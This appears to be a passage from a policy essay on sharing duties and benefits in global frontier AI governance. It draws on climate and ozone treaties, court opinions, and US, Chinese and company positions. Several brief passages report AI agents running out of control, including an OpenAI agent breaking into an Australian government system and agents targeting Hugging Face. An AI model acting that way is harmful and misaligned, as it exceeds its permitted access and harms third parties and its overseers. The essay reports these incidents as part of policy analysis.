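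The table gives their four types, with the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call that seem to fit each one.

| Type | Main aim | Examples | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Use AI for development | Most African Union members | Kenya, South Africa |
| Rule-balancing | Adapt outside rules on safety and compliance | The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN | Singapore |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Control its own technology and rules | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | The United Arab Emirates |
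| External-embedding | Work through existing regional and global bodies | Pacific and Caribbean islands | None |

Island countries were the only type missing from the call at its launch. This fits Cai and Guan's account that many small islands rely on UNESCO or regional organizations for their AI rules because they cannot write their own. A prime minister with no AI specialists may not sign a statement about frontier models until someone has explained it. But 20 countries are a small sample, and perhaps nobody asked the islands in time.

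Singapore and Tuvalu show how much small states can differ. Both are low-lying island countries in the Alliance of Small Island States, but Singapore has some of the highest incomes in the world, its own AI researchers and about 600 times as many people as Tuvalu. If governments slowed frontier AI for five years, Singapore could lose a lot of income and Tuvalu would lose very little, so it makes sense that Singapore dismissed a pause. Singapore also tests AI models itself already, while Tuvalu would need another country or a regional center to do it.

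Yet these differences in wealth existed in 1990 too, and they did not prevent a common front on climate. Singapore could afford sea walls that Tuvalu could not, but rising water threatened both. Neither country controls the AI companies that create the danger, and both would suffer if a frontier model caused a pandemic. So small states share an interest in testing, incident reporting and a voice in the rules, though their interests probably differ on how fast AI should develop and who should get the next shipment of chips.

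Cai and Guan expect countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues. They give affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services as examples, but do not mention catastrophe. They also argue that inclusion depends less on "seats at the table" than on giving countries the ability to evaluate models and regulate what they buy. This argument suits China, which offers such help, but it is still true for Barbados. Mottley's kill switch would need engineers who can tell when to use it. Cai and Guan also want governments to include clauses in their AI contracts that prevent lock-in to one supplier, which would make the switch easier to use.

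### Asking the court about AI

No government appears to have proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, though this would be one of the easier parts of the climate campaign to copy. The court can hear a lawsuit between states only if both have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China has done so in general. An advisory opinion needs no such consent. The General Assembly can request one by a vote in which Tuvalu counts as much as China and no state has a veto.

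Druzin and colleagues have supplied much of the legal argument. They believe states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large the risk is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI.

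The court's climate opinion partly supports their argument, because it treated precaution as part of due diligence and held governments responsible for regulating private companies. But the duty it described concerns the environment, which a cyberattack or a runaway AI agent may not harm. A lawyer for Barbados would have to rely on the older, more general rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of others. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what precaution requires. The right to life is also hard to invoke, because governments usually have to protect that right only for people under their own authority, and the United States would surely deny that this includes Barbadians.

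Nuclear weapons are a better precedent than climate change for a disaster that has not happened yet. In 1994 the UN General Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the International Court of Justice whether using or threatening to use them could ever be legal. Two years later, the court held that doing so would generally be illegal, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. The nuclear powers kept their weapons, and in 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only three of the cases went forward, and the court dismissed all three without deciding whether those states had broken the law.

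An opinion on AI could therefore disappoint the countries that asked for it, and a cautious answer might even help a government that prefers not to regulate. The question would also have to stay relevant while the judges considered it, and they took 28 months to answer the one on climate. The UN's scientific panel found that AI agents' abilities double every four to seven months. At that rate, they would double between four and seven times in 28 months. A question about states' duties toward dangerous technology in general would stay relevant longer than one about any particular kind of model.

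## The view that those who build AI owe more, as in climate law

A court could confirm that every state has duties on AI without settling how much more the United States must do than Tuvalu. Climate law divides duties through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which states that are more to blame or have more means must do more. Applied to AI, the principle would give heavier duties to the states whose companies build frontier models.

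The climate principle would also strengthen developing countries' requests for help. The G77 asked only for voluntary contributions, but under this principle a rich government that gave nothing would be neglecting a duty.

### From Rio to Paris

At the 1992 UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities." They gave two reasons in Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration. States had contributed unequally to environmental damage, and developed countries accepted a particular responsibility because of the pressure they put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command." The declaration was not binding, and the United States formally rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied legal liability.

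The climate convention, which governments signed at the same conference, is binding. In Article 3 they added "and respective capabilities" to the principle and agreed that developed countries "should take the lead." The added wording let rich governments accept larger duties because they were rich, without admitting that they had done anything wrong. The same article covers the special needs of poor and vulnerable countries, the right to sustainable development, and precaution.

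The convention also had fixed lists of countries. Annex I named the industrialized ones, including Russia and much of Eastern Europe, and the shorter Annex II named those that had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for 38 countries and the European Community, with the aim of cutting their combined emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels. All other countries, including China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, had no limit.

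The lists became outdated as countries' emissions and wealth changed. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, and Qatar and Singapore became richer than most of the countries with limits, but none of the three ever received a limit. Before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited US emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

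The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no lists of countries, and each government sets its own target. Developed countries "should" continue to lead in cutting emissions and "shall" provide money, while other countries may contribute if they wish. Governments kept the principle but added "in the light of different national circumstances," a phrase the United States and China had worked out together a year earlier. A country's duties can therefore grow as it gets richer, and the International Court of Justice read the phrase that way in its 2025 opinion. But nobody can say exactly what any country owes. The United States left the agreement despite these softer terms, and its withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, according to Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*.

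### Three reasons to owe more

The principle gives some states heavier duties than others on three grounds: contribution to the problem, ability to pay, and the need to develop. These grounds apply to AI in quite different ways.

Contribution works differently in AI than in climate law because AI has no equivalent of historical emissions. Carbon dioxide from a factory in 1900 is still warming the planet, so Britain owes a lot for its past emissions. The model OpenAI trained in 2020 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe now. Past work adds to today's risk mainly through research that others built on and models that anyone can still download and modify. The heaviest duties should therefore go to states whose companies are now training the most dangerous models, and a newcomer would owe as much for its first frontier model as the United States owes for its latest.

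Latecomers have a fair complaint. In climate talks, developing countries argue that early emitters used up most of the carbon the atmosphere can safely absorb. American and Chinese AI companies similarly gained their lead while few binding safety rules applied to them, and a Brazilian company starting today might have to pay for tests they never faced. This is a good reason for the leading companies to subsidize its tests, but not for it to skip them.

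Ability to pay is the easiest ground to apply. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, a research paper for the South Centre, puts global investment in AI at more than $1.5 trillion, most of it in a few large economies. The $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed would need only 0.2% of that sum. This ground also has support outside climate law. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a wider approach in international law that ties a state's duties to its capabilities, with Kyoto as a leading example.

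Poor countries' need to develop is just as real. According to Danish, 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries, and closing the digital divide by 2030 would cost $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion. In climate law, this need justified letting poor countries' emissions rise, because people needed electricity and the cheapest power stations burned coal.

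By the same reasoning, poor countries have a strong claim to use AI but only a weak claim to build frontier models without safety rules. A Kenyan hospital can benefit from a diagnostic model even if Kenya never trains a frontier model. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) argues that adapting open models for local languages, farming and health care delivers most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, a strict rule for frontier training would take little away from most developing countries.

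### Who would be on the list

In 1992 one list could serve all three purposes, because the countries that had emitted the most were mostly also rich and industrialized. With AI, these groups no longer match. If governments reused the Kyoto list for AI, Portugal would have heavier duties than China.

A new list would need a test, and each of the obvious ones has a flaw. Computing power is measurable, and a test based on it would give China one-fifth of the American burden, on the UN panel's figures. A test based on notable models from 2025 would give China about three-fifths of the American burden. The location of the machines can also mislead, because an American company may control a data center in Abu Dhabi.

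A test based on company headquarters would put the duty on the government with the most power over the company. But companies can move their headquarters. Manus, an AI agent startup founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. A test based on national income would be harder to manipulate, but income doesn't measure danger, and the test would give Norway heavy duties even though it has hardly any AI industry.

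It would be better to apply the three grounds separately, so that those who build AI have safety duties, those who can afford to pay do so, and those who need help receive it. The table shows how this might work.

| State | On the Kyoto list | Builds frontier AI | Can afford to pay | What it might owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full safety duties and the largest payment |
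| China | No | Yes | In part | Full safety duties and a smaller payment |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Not yet, but hosts large data centers | Yes | Inspection of data centers and a payment |
| India | No | Not yet, but data centers are growing fast | No | Inspection of data centers |
| Norway | Yes | No | Yes | A payment |
| Malawi | No | No | No | Only the common minimum, with help to meet it |

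China is the hardest case politically. In environmental talks it defends the division between developed and developing countries, which favors it there, but on AI it would have to accept duties that no other large developing country yet had. It could hardly argue that it lacks the ability to meet them, since GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that both China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for managing frontier AI risks.

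The Gulf states escaped duties under Kyoto despite their wealth, and would have no good argument for escaping similar duties for AI. Hosting data centers gives them some control over what happens in them, but also exposes them and their neighbors to new dangers. Stauffacher describes how attacks on Gulf data centers in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in nearby countries that had no part in the fighting.

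India's duties would depend on what its own companies and the foreign companies operating there do. It should not have to pay, because its income is under $3,000 per person. But if an American company trained a frontier model in Gujarat, India would have to let inspectors in, and an Indian company that trained one would face the same tests as OpenAI.

### What people have proposed for AI

Some proposals concern AI's carbon emissions rather than the danger of the models. Ray (2022), in *Common but Different Futures*, wanted to revive the principle for AI's effect on the climate. It applies almost unchanged there, because a data center's emissions are like any others. Ray, a researcher at an Indian think tank, found that the United States had 39.5% of the "availability zones" (groups of data centers) of four large cloud companies. She also urged developing countries to weigh the harm their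 own AI plans could do to the climate, so her version would not excuse them from acting.

Governments took up a related subject in December 2025, when the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI. Kenya proposed it, and Armenia and the European Union co-sponsored it, according to the Council of the EU. During the preparatory talks, the African Group, supported by China, Iran and Syria, complained that the assembly's draft resolutions in general gave the principle too little space, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported. Several developing countries linked the principle to help from developed ones, according to Third World Network, which suggests that they valued it largely as a claim to money and technology.

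Civil society groups have gone furthest in applying the principle to AI itself. In a submission to the UN in May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to recognize it as "a ground norm for international AI governance." CADE reported that the Forum, which has 45 member organizations, repeated the demand in July with the Global South Alliance, which has 26. They based the demand on their complaint about extractivism.

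Their joint statement calls for global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models in the South. CIPESA (2026), an African member of the Alliance, published it in full. The statement blames a few American and Chinese corporations for the problem, but describes the result as a flow of wealth from South to North. Lean took the proposal to mean a division of duties between developed and developing countries. On that reading, China would not be among the countries that pay, even though the statement blames Chinese corporations.

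In May the Forum asked for mandatory risk assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems, and for precaution as the starting point for all AI development. But it did not ask for heavier safety duties on states that build frontier models.

On catastrophic risk, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a University of Oxford paper, comes closest to this view. It argues that AI safety needs broad cooperation, but that this must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and the states with the most power over them. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes making developers pay in proportion to risk. They would need permits for computing power, weighted by danger, and the money from auctioning the permits could finance AI infrastructure and auditing in emerging economies.

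No government appears to have proposed the principle by name for catastrophic AI risk. At their July 2025 summit, the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India and China, called for AI rules that address the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South." The Brazilian hosts' summary on BRICS Brasil describes developed and developing countries contributing "within their respective roles and responsibilities." This resembles the climate wording but creates no obligations.

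Other proposals borrow climate institutions instead. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* suggests an AI hub modeled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which helps developing countries obtain technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues for the China-based World Internet Conference, takes the climate regime's scientific panel as its model. China can more easily support these proposals because an institution can help poor countries without anyone deciding which states are to blame.

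A claim to a share of AI can also rest on human rights law rather than climate law. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that states have a duty to close the AI divide under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which commits them to international cooperation. They would judge arrangements by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether countries gain capacity. The argument is weakened because the United States, unlike China, has not ratified the covenant.

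### Harm that has not happened yet

The most obvious objection is that climate duties rest on damage industrialized countries have already done. Frontier AI has not caused a catastrophe, so a government can reasonably ask what it is supposed to make up for.

AI has caused some harm across borders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who is accountable when AI goes global* describes cancer detection systems that misdiagnose patients in the Global South because developers trained them on data from high-income countries. Such harm may justify better testing or compensating the patients. But it is a poor basis for duties about catastrophe, because software that misses a tumor has little to do with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

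A better reply is that much of climate law aims to prevent future harm. When governments signed the climate convention in 1992, most of the expected damage lay decades ahead. They agreed in Article 3 to act before the science was certain, and Druzin and colleagues argue that this precautionary approach has since expanded to cover any threat to humanity's existence. International law's older no-harm rule also requires states to take care before an accident happens, just as nuclear plants should be inspected before they fail.

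AI still differs from climate change, because by 1992 the emissions had happened and the physics of warming was well understood, while a frontier model may never hurt anyone. The reply therefore works well for duties to prevent harm, such as testing and reporting, but much less well for payments that treat builders as if they had already done the damage. Ability to pay is a safer basis for asking them for money, because it does not depend on proving fault.

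### Why safety exemptions would be dangerous

The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries. If an AI agreement also exempted them from safety rules, a company could avoid the rules by training its next model in an exempt country.

The climate regime had this problem on a smaller scale. When a rich country makes pollution expensive, some factories move abroad, but most stay, so most of the benefit remains. With AI, moving a single training run could defeat the purpose of the agreement if that run produced a model that escaped human control. The host country would not gain much safety from being exempt, because a disaster that began in its data center could kill its own people.

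Supporters of the climate principle can reply that all states can follow the same minimum safety rules while paying different amounts and meeting secondary duties on different schedules. Stauffacher proposes something close to this. His binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to systems that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Below that level, states would cooperate voluntarily or make their own rules.

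He insists that the rules follow "what systems can do, not who built them," so they would apply equally to American, Chinese and European models. In return, developing countries would get access to computing power, open models and money, a bargain like that of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also combines a common system for evaluating frontier models with fairer access, in one framework agreement with annexes. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would sort AI systems by risk, exempting low-risk ones from international rules and licensing dangerous ones based on common safety standards.

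A threshold based on computing power would apply the same rules to every country, but most of the work would fall on those who build frontier models, which is fair. Malawi would have the same safety duties as the United States, but since nobody in Malawi trains frontier models, it would have almost nothing to do. The rules wouldn't have to list which countries owe more. The threshold would need regular revision, though, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

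Shipping offers a precedent for a common minimum. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, so exempting ships registered in developing countries would have encouraged owners to move their registrations there. In 2011, governments at the International Maritime Organization voted 49 to 5 to apply energy-efficiency rules to new ships wherever they were registered, and included a provision on technical help for developing countries. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among the five against, so a common minimum for AI might also face opposition from large developing countries.

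### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known example of equal rules with unequal help is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty in which governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The same final goal eventually applied to every country, but poorer countries had longer to reach it and richer countries paid much of the cost.

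A developing country could delay each step by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. Governments later tightened the treaty, requiring developed countries to stop using CFCs by 1996, except for a few essential uses, and developing countries to stop by 2010. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. For example, it could pay an Indian refrigerator factory the difference in cost between its old equipment and equipment that works without CFCs.

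The fund began with $160 million for three years, and governments promised another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both did. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, and rich countries have contributed roughly $5 billion since it started. Developed and developing countries each hold seven seats on its governing committee, and decisions need a majority in each group. The G77's requests on AI have so far produced nothing comparable.

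The Montreal Protocol used penalties as well as money. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) explains that members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits the treaty's success to this mix of incentives and penalties, along with binding commitments and regular reporting. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

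The fund is the part most worth copying. An AI version could pay for testing laboratories, incident-response teams and inspectors in countries that cannot afford them. Like the original, it would pay for safety. The civil society networks want money for data centers and home-grown models, which may be justified on other grounds but would not make frontier AI safer.

The grace period is more dangerous to copy. Ten more years of CFCs in poor countries did limited and fairly predictable damage, but a single untested frontier model could cause a catastrophe. Governments could safely give Kenya extra years to set up a national safety institute or an incident register, but if a company trained a frontier model there, testing could not safely wait. The per-person limit would also work badly, because it would favor China and India for their large populations, which do not make their models any safer.

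In comments on posts by Dlal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that ozone was an easy problem because few factories made the chemicals and substitutes were easy to find. Another replied that only a handful of companies build frontier AI. That is true, but it doesn't address substitutes. Chemical companies could stop selling CFCs and make money from the replacements, while an AI company that gives up its most powerful model may have nothing as profitable to sell instead.

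Cheating would also be harder to catch. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because the gas shows up in air samples taken far away. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would need access to data centers and records of who bought the chips.

The trade penalties would depend on the same chips. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to any country that rejected the common safety rules, which would quickly stop a newcomer from training frontier models. This penalty would be much harder to use against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or against China, which is building its own.

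## How the producing states and companies answer

Any system of shared duties or trade penalties would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither has offered it. American officials reject global rules on AI but say other countries can share in the gains by buying American products. Chinese officials support the UN and offer poorer countries training, open models and a place in a new organization. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic concede more than either government, since they say their companies should not make decisions about AI alone.

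### The American case against global rules

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" centralized control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026, Common Dreams reported. By September 2026 he would accept dialogue, as long as it did not move toward global governance. But he told the Council that worries about losing control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

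The main American argument is that rules would delay the benefits of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution," as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported. If AI is about to produce cheap energy and new medicines, people will die because of a delay, many of them in poor countries. Nigeria's government makes much the same point. This is a good argument against slow or badly written rules, and against any pause if the risk is small. If the risk is several percent, American officials also have to show that the benefits are worth the risk for people in Kenya. They have not tried to do this, and Trump denies that the danger is real.

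Kratsios also complained in New Delhi that too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear," TheNigeriaLawyer reported. He said this five months before the Dialogue's first session in Geneva, where the G77 did not mention catastrophe.

Another reason is distrust of the people who would write the rules. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized international efforts for "burdensome regulations," cultural agendas at odds with American values and growing Chinese influence, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The worry has some basis, because dictatorships have votes at the UN and China has worked hard to gain influence there. But it is an argument about how to design an institution, and it does not explain why Malawi should have no say over a risk to Malawians.

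The American government takes some precautions at home. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before releasing it. GCSP describes the system as built around cybersecurity, with no mandatory licensing. Testing models before release could protect Kenyans too, because a company that finds a dangerous flaw may fix it for everyone, but Kenya's government cannot ask for a particular test or see the results.

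Trump's own summary, quoted in Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), was "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice can prosecute a company that breaks American law, but prosecution, like liability law, is no use against a disaster that would leave no one to bring a case.

### Buying American AI

Kratsios told the Council that he wanted allies and partners to share in AI's benefits. They would do so mainly through trade. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of American companies can put together packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications for a particular country or region. The government can then support a sale with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees. CSIS describes the aim as worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models to maintain American dominance.

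A purchase can still leave the buyer much better off. If a Ghanaian hospital pays $50,000 a year for a system that saves it $200,000, it gains $150,000 a year, whatever American officials intended. Loans could help governments that cannot pay at once, but the program offers little to a country too poor to borrow.

Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, has tried to answer the complaint that buyers become dependent. In June 2026 he told a summit of the American-led group Pax Silica that countries should not try to control every part of the supply chain. He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

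Helberg is right that Malawi should not build a chip factory. But contributing to breakthroughs takes researchers, universities and computing power, roughly what the G77 asked for in Geneva. A country that has only bought a finished system cannot contribute much. It also remains exposed to changes in American policy, and few poor countries have as much to bargain with as the United Arab Emirates. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the United States relaxed its limits on AI chips for the Emirates after their support in the conflict with Iran.

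The American answer worsens the problem for countries that complain they have no say in AI rules. American officials oppose rules that all countries would write together, but they want American rules to spread along with American products. A country that buys these products could end up following standards it had no part in setting, which is what Congo's foreign minister complained about.

### Argentina's answer

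President Javier Milei rejects regulation on principle. He told the General Assembly that state control over AI innovation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create," as Jahangir and Hendrix recorded. Like the G77, he worries about concentrated power, but he thinks governments are the threat.

Milei's argument has some merit. Expensive licenses often protect the companies that already have them, and a startup in Córdoba would find it harder to pay for months of safety tests than Google would. But his argument overlooks the power that a few companies already have over what everyone else can build, and deregulation in Buenos Aires does not reduce that power.

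His offer of limited liability for companies that operate AI agents is more troubling. Suppose a company runs an agent from a data center in Patagonia, and the agent breaks into a bank in Uruguay. Argentina would get the investment, but Uruguayans might be unable to recover their losses from the company. Although Argentina builds no frontier models, it could profit from a risk that neighboring developing countries bear.

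Milei's policy might bring Argentina a larger share of the gains, but it does not address the other two complaints. Its example matters mainly because it weakens any claim that developing countries as a whole want stricter rules for AI builders.

### China's answer

At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony," according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He said that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology and that companies should accept public oversight, and he urged cooperation on open-source models. In Geneva, Chinese officials had presented their country's cheap open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality.

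China had also promised training. Its action plan of September 2024 included ten AI courses for developing countries by the end of 2025. If each course took 40 people, that would be 400 people for more than 130 countries, or about three per country. Three trained people could make a real difference to a small ministry, but they are much less than the universities and research centers that Uruguay requested on behalf of the G77.

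China's open models are more useful than the courses. A Senegalese engineer who has downloaded one can adapt it to Wolof and keep using it even if the company later stops offering it. This partly answers the G77's objection to being offered only access, but Senegal still has to buy the chips needed to run a large model from someone else.

The Chinese position closely fits China's commercial interests. Roytburg reported that looser American controls on advanced chips were one of President Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. At the Security Council that week, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." The warning serves China's AI companies as well as a Pakistani university that cannot get chips. Pakistan may be sincere, but a rule that made chips easier to buy would help China far more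 than Pakistan.

Xi went further than Trump on risk, saying in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. The important question for other countries is whether they could check that China keeps to this. The Chinese government carries out the public oversight of Chinese companies, and a Kenyan has no more influence over that government than over the American one. China's support for the UN would mean much more if China let a UN body examine its frontier models before release.

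### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, with the official aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair." CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the plan as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

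The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At least eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 37.

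| Date in 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| July 16 | 29 founders, among them Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Venezuela |
| July 30 | Dominica |
| July 31 | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam |

China has recruited Dominica, a Caribbean island of about 70,000 people and one of the small island states that were missing from the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch. Kazakhstan signed both, so a government can evidently accept Chinese help and still support independent testing of frontier models.

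The benefits to members are still vague. The original proposal offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. It also lists wider access to AI as an objective. Neither RCC nor Xinhua mentions a budget, a supply of chips or a right to any particular service.

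Common standards could help a small country by making it easier to change suppliers. They could also make it easier for Chinese companies to sell to members, if the members adopt standards that Chinese products already meet. The American export program has the same aim for American standards.

The organization gives countries such as Togo and Tanzania more say than the American offer does, since they at least have seats. Those seats will matter more if members can outvote China on an issue it cares about. The promise of "safe" AI would need some means of enforcement to reduce catastrophic risk, but none of the three functions in RCC's account involves testing frontier models or restricting their release. The organization also has no authority over OpenAI or Google, because the United States is not a member.

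### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Chinese spokesman said that the two powers needed to make AI serve the "common welfare of the international community," according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first round of talks in New York in September. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

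Within days the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps the usual term. In November Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

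As of November 17, the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Still, the channel is the only joint step the two main producing states have agreed to take about the danger. If a runaway American AI agent attacked Chinese power stations, a quick explanation through the channel might prevent a war.

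The agreement does not entitle other countries to a warning. The News International reported that an OpenAI agent broke into one of the Australian government's systems and that the government learned of it only months later. It would not have found out any sooner through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

Nuclear safety offers a better model. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986, Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Soviet officials admitted the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify any other state the accident may affect. The United States and China, which both belong to the convention, could accept a similar duty for AI without giving the UN any power over their companies, so the American objection to global governance is a weak reason to refuse.

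The channel also shows that the American government rejects universal international arrangements on AI but will negotiate with a country that has its own frontier models.

### What the companies told the Security Council

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone." He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape those decisions, and he also wanted international standards and quick reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said managing the risks was too big a task for any one company.

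This concedes most of the complaint about voice, but it leaves open whose governments should decide.

Amodei's plan would do more for other countries. He proposed starting with agreements that every state could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and finally a global alert system. That system could warn countries such as Australia or Kenya, which the US-China channel does not do. But Amodei cannot create the system himself, and the US government opposes most of what it would require.

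Both men promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after calling for the industry to "pace the frontier." That does not prove bad faith, because the new models may be safe enough to release, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' own assurances that they are.

Altman also denied that OpenAI was trapped in a race, saying that it had slowed down before and would do so again. AI companies usually defend their pace by arguing that a less careful rival would overtake them if they stopped. If Altman is right, OpenAI cannot use that defense, and if it continues while believing that its work might endanger humanity, it is choosing to impose that risk.

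Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was targeted by OpenAI's runaway agents in July, told the Council that the bigger danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. When his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese one. Roytburg adds that a few rich companies can most easily afford the extensive testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic favor. A safety regime could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe but further concentrate the gains from AI.

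### What the companies have promised to share

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to use any influence it gets over highly autonomous AI "for the benefit of all." Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Neither commitment entitles any country to anything. The companies' more specific promises vary greatly in size.

| Company | Promise | Size |
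|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its foundation's initial spending on health and on protection against AI's dangers | $25 billion, for use anywhere |
| OpenAI | A free year of a basic subscription in India, from November 2025 | About $50 per user |
| Anthropic | Its founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth | Depends on the company's value |
| Google | Support for AI research and skills in Africa, announced in 2025 | $37 million |
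| Microsoft | Investment in AI across the Global South by 2030 | $50 billion |

Microsoft's figure is the largest, but it is an investment the company expects to profit from. It could still bring data centers, internet connections and jobs to places that lack them. Google's $37 million is closer to a gift, and it is less than the average hourly revenue of Google's parent company in 2025. OpenAI's free subscriptions in India give people access for a year and give the company a chance to turn them into paying customers.

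OpenAI once had something closer to a real benefit-sharing arrangement. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent, whose mission was to benefit humanity. If profits had far exceeded the cap, most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit. The company removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% instead.

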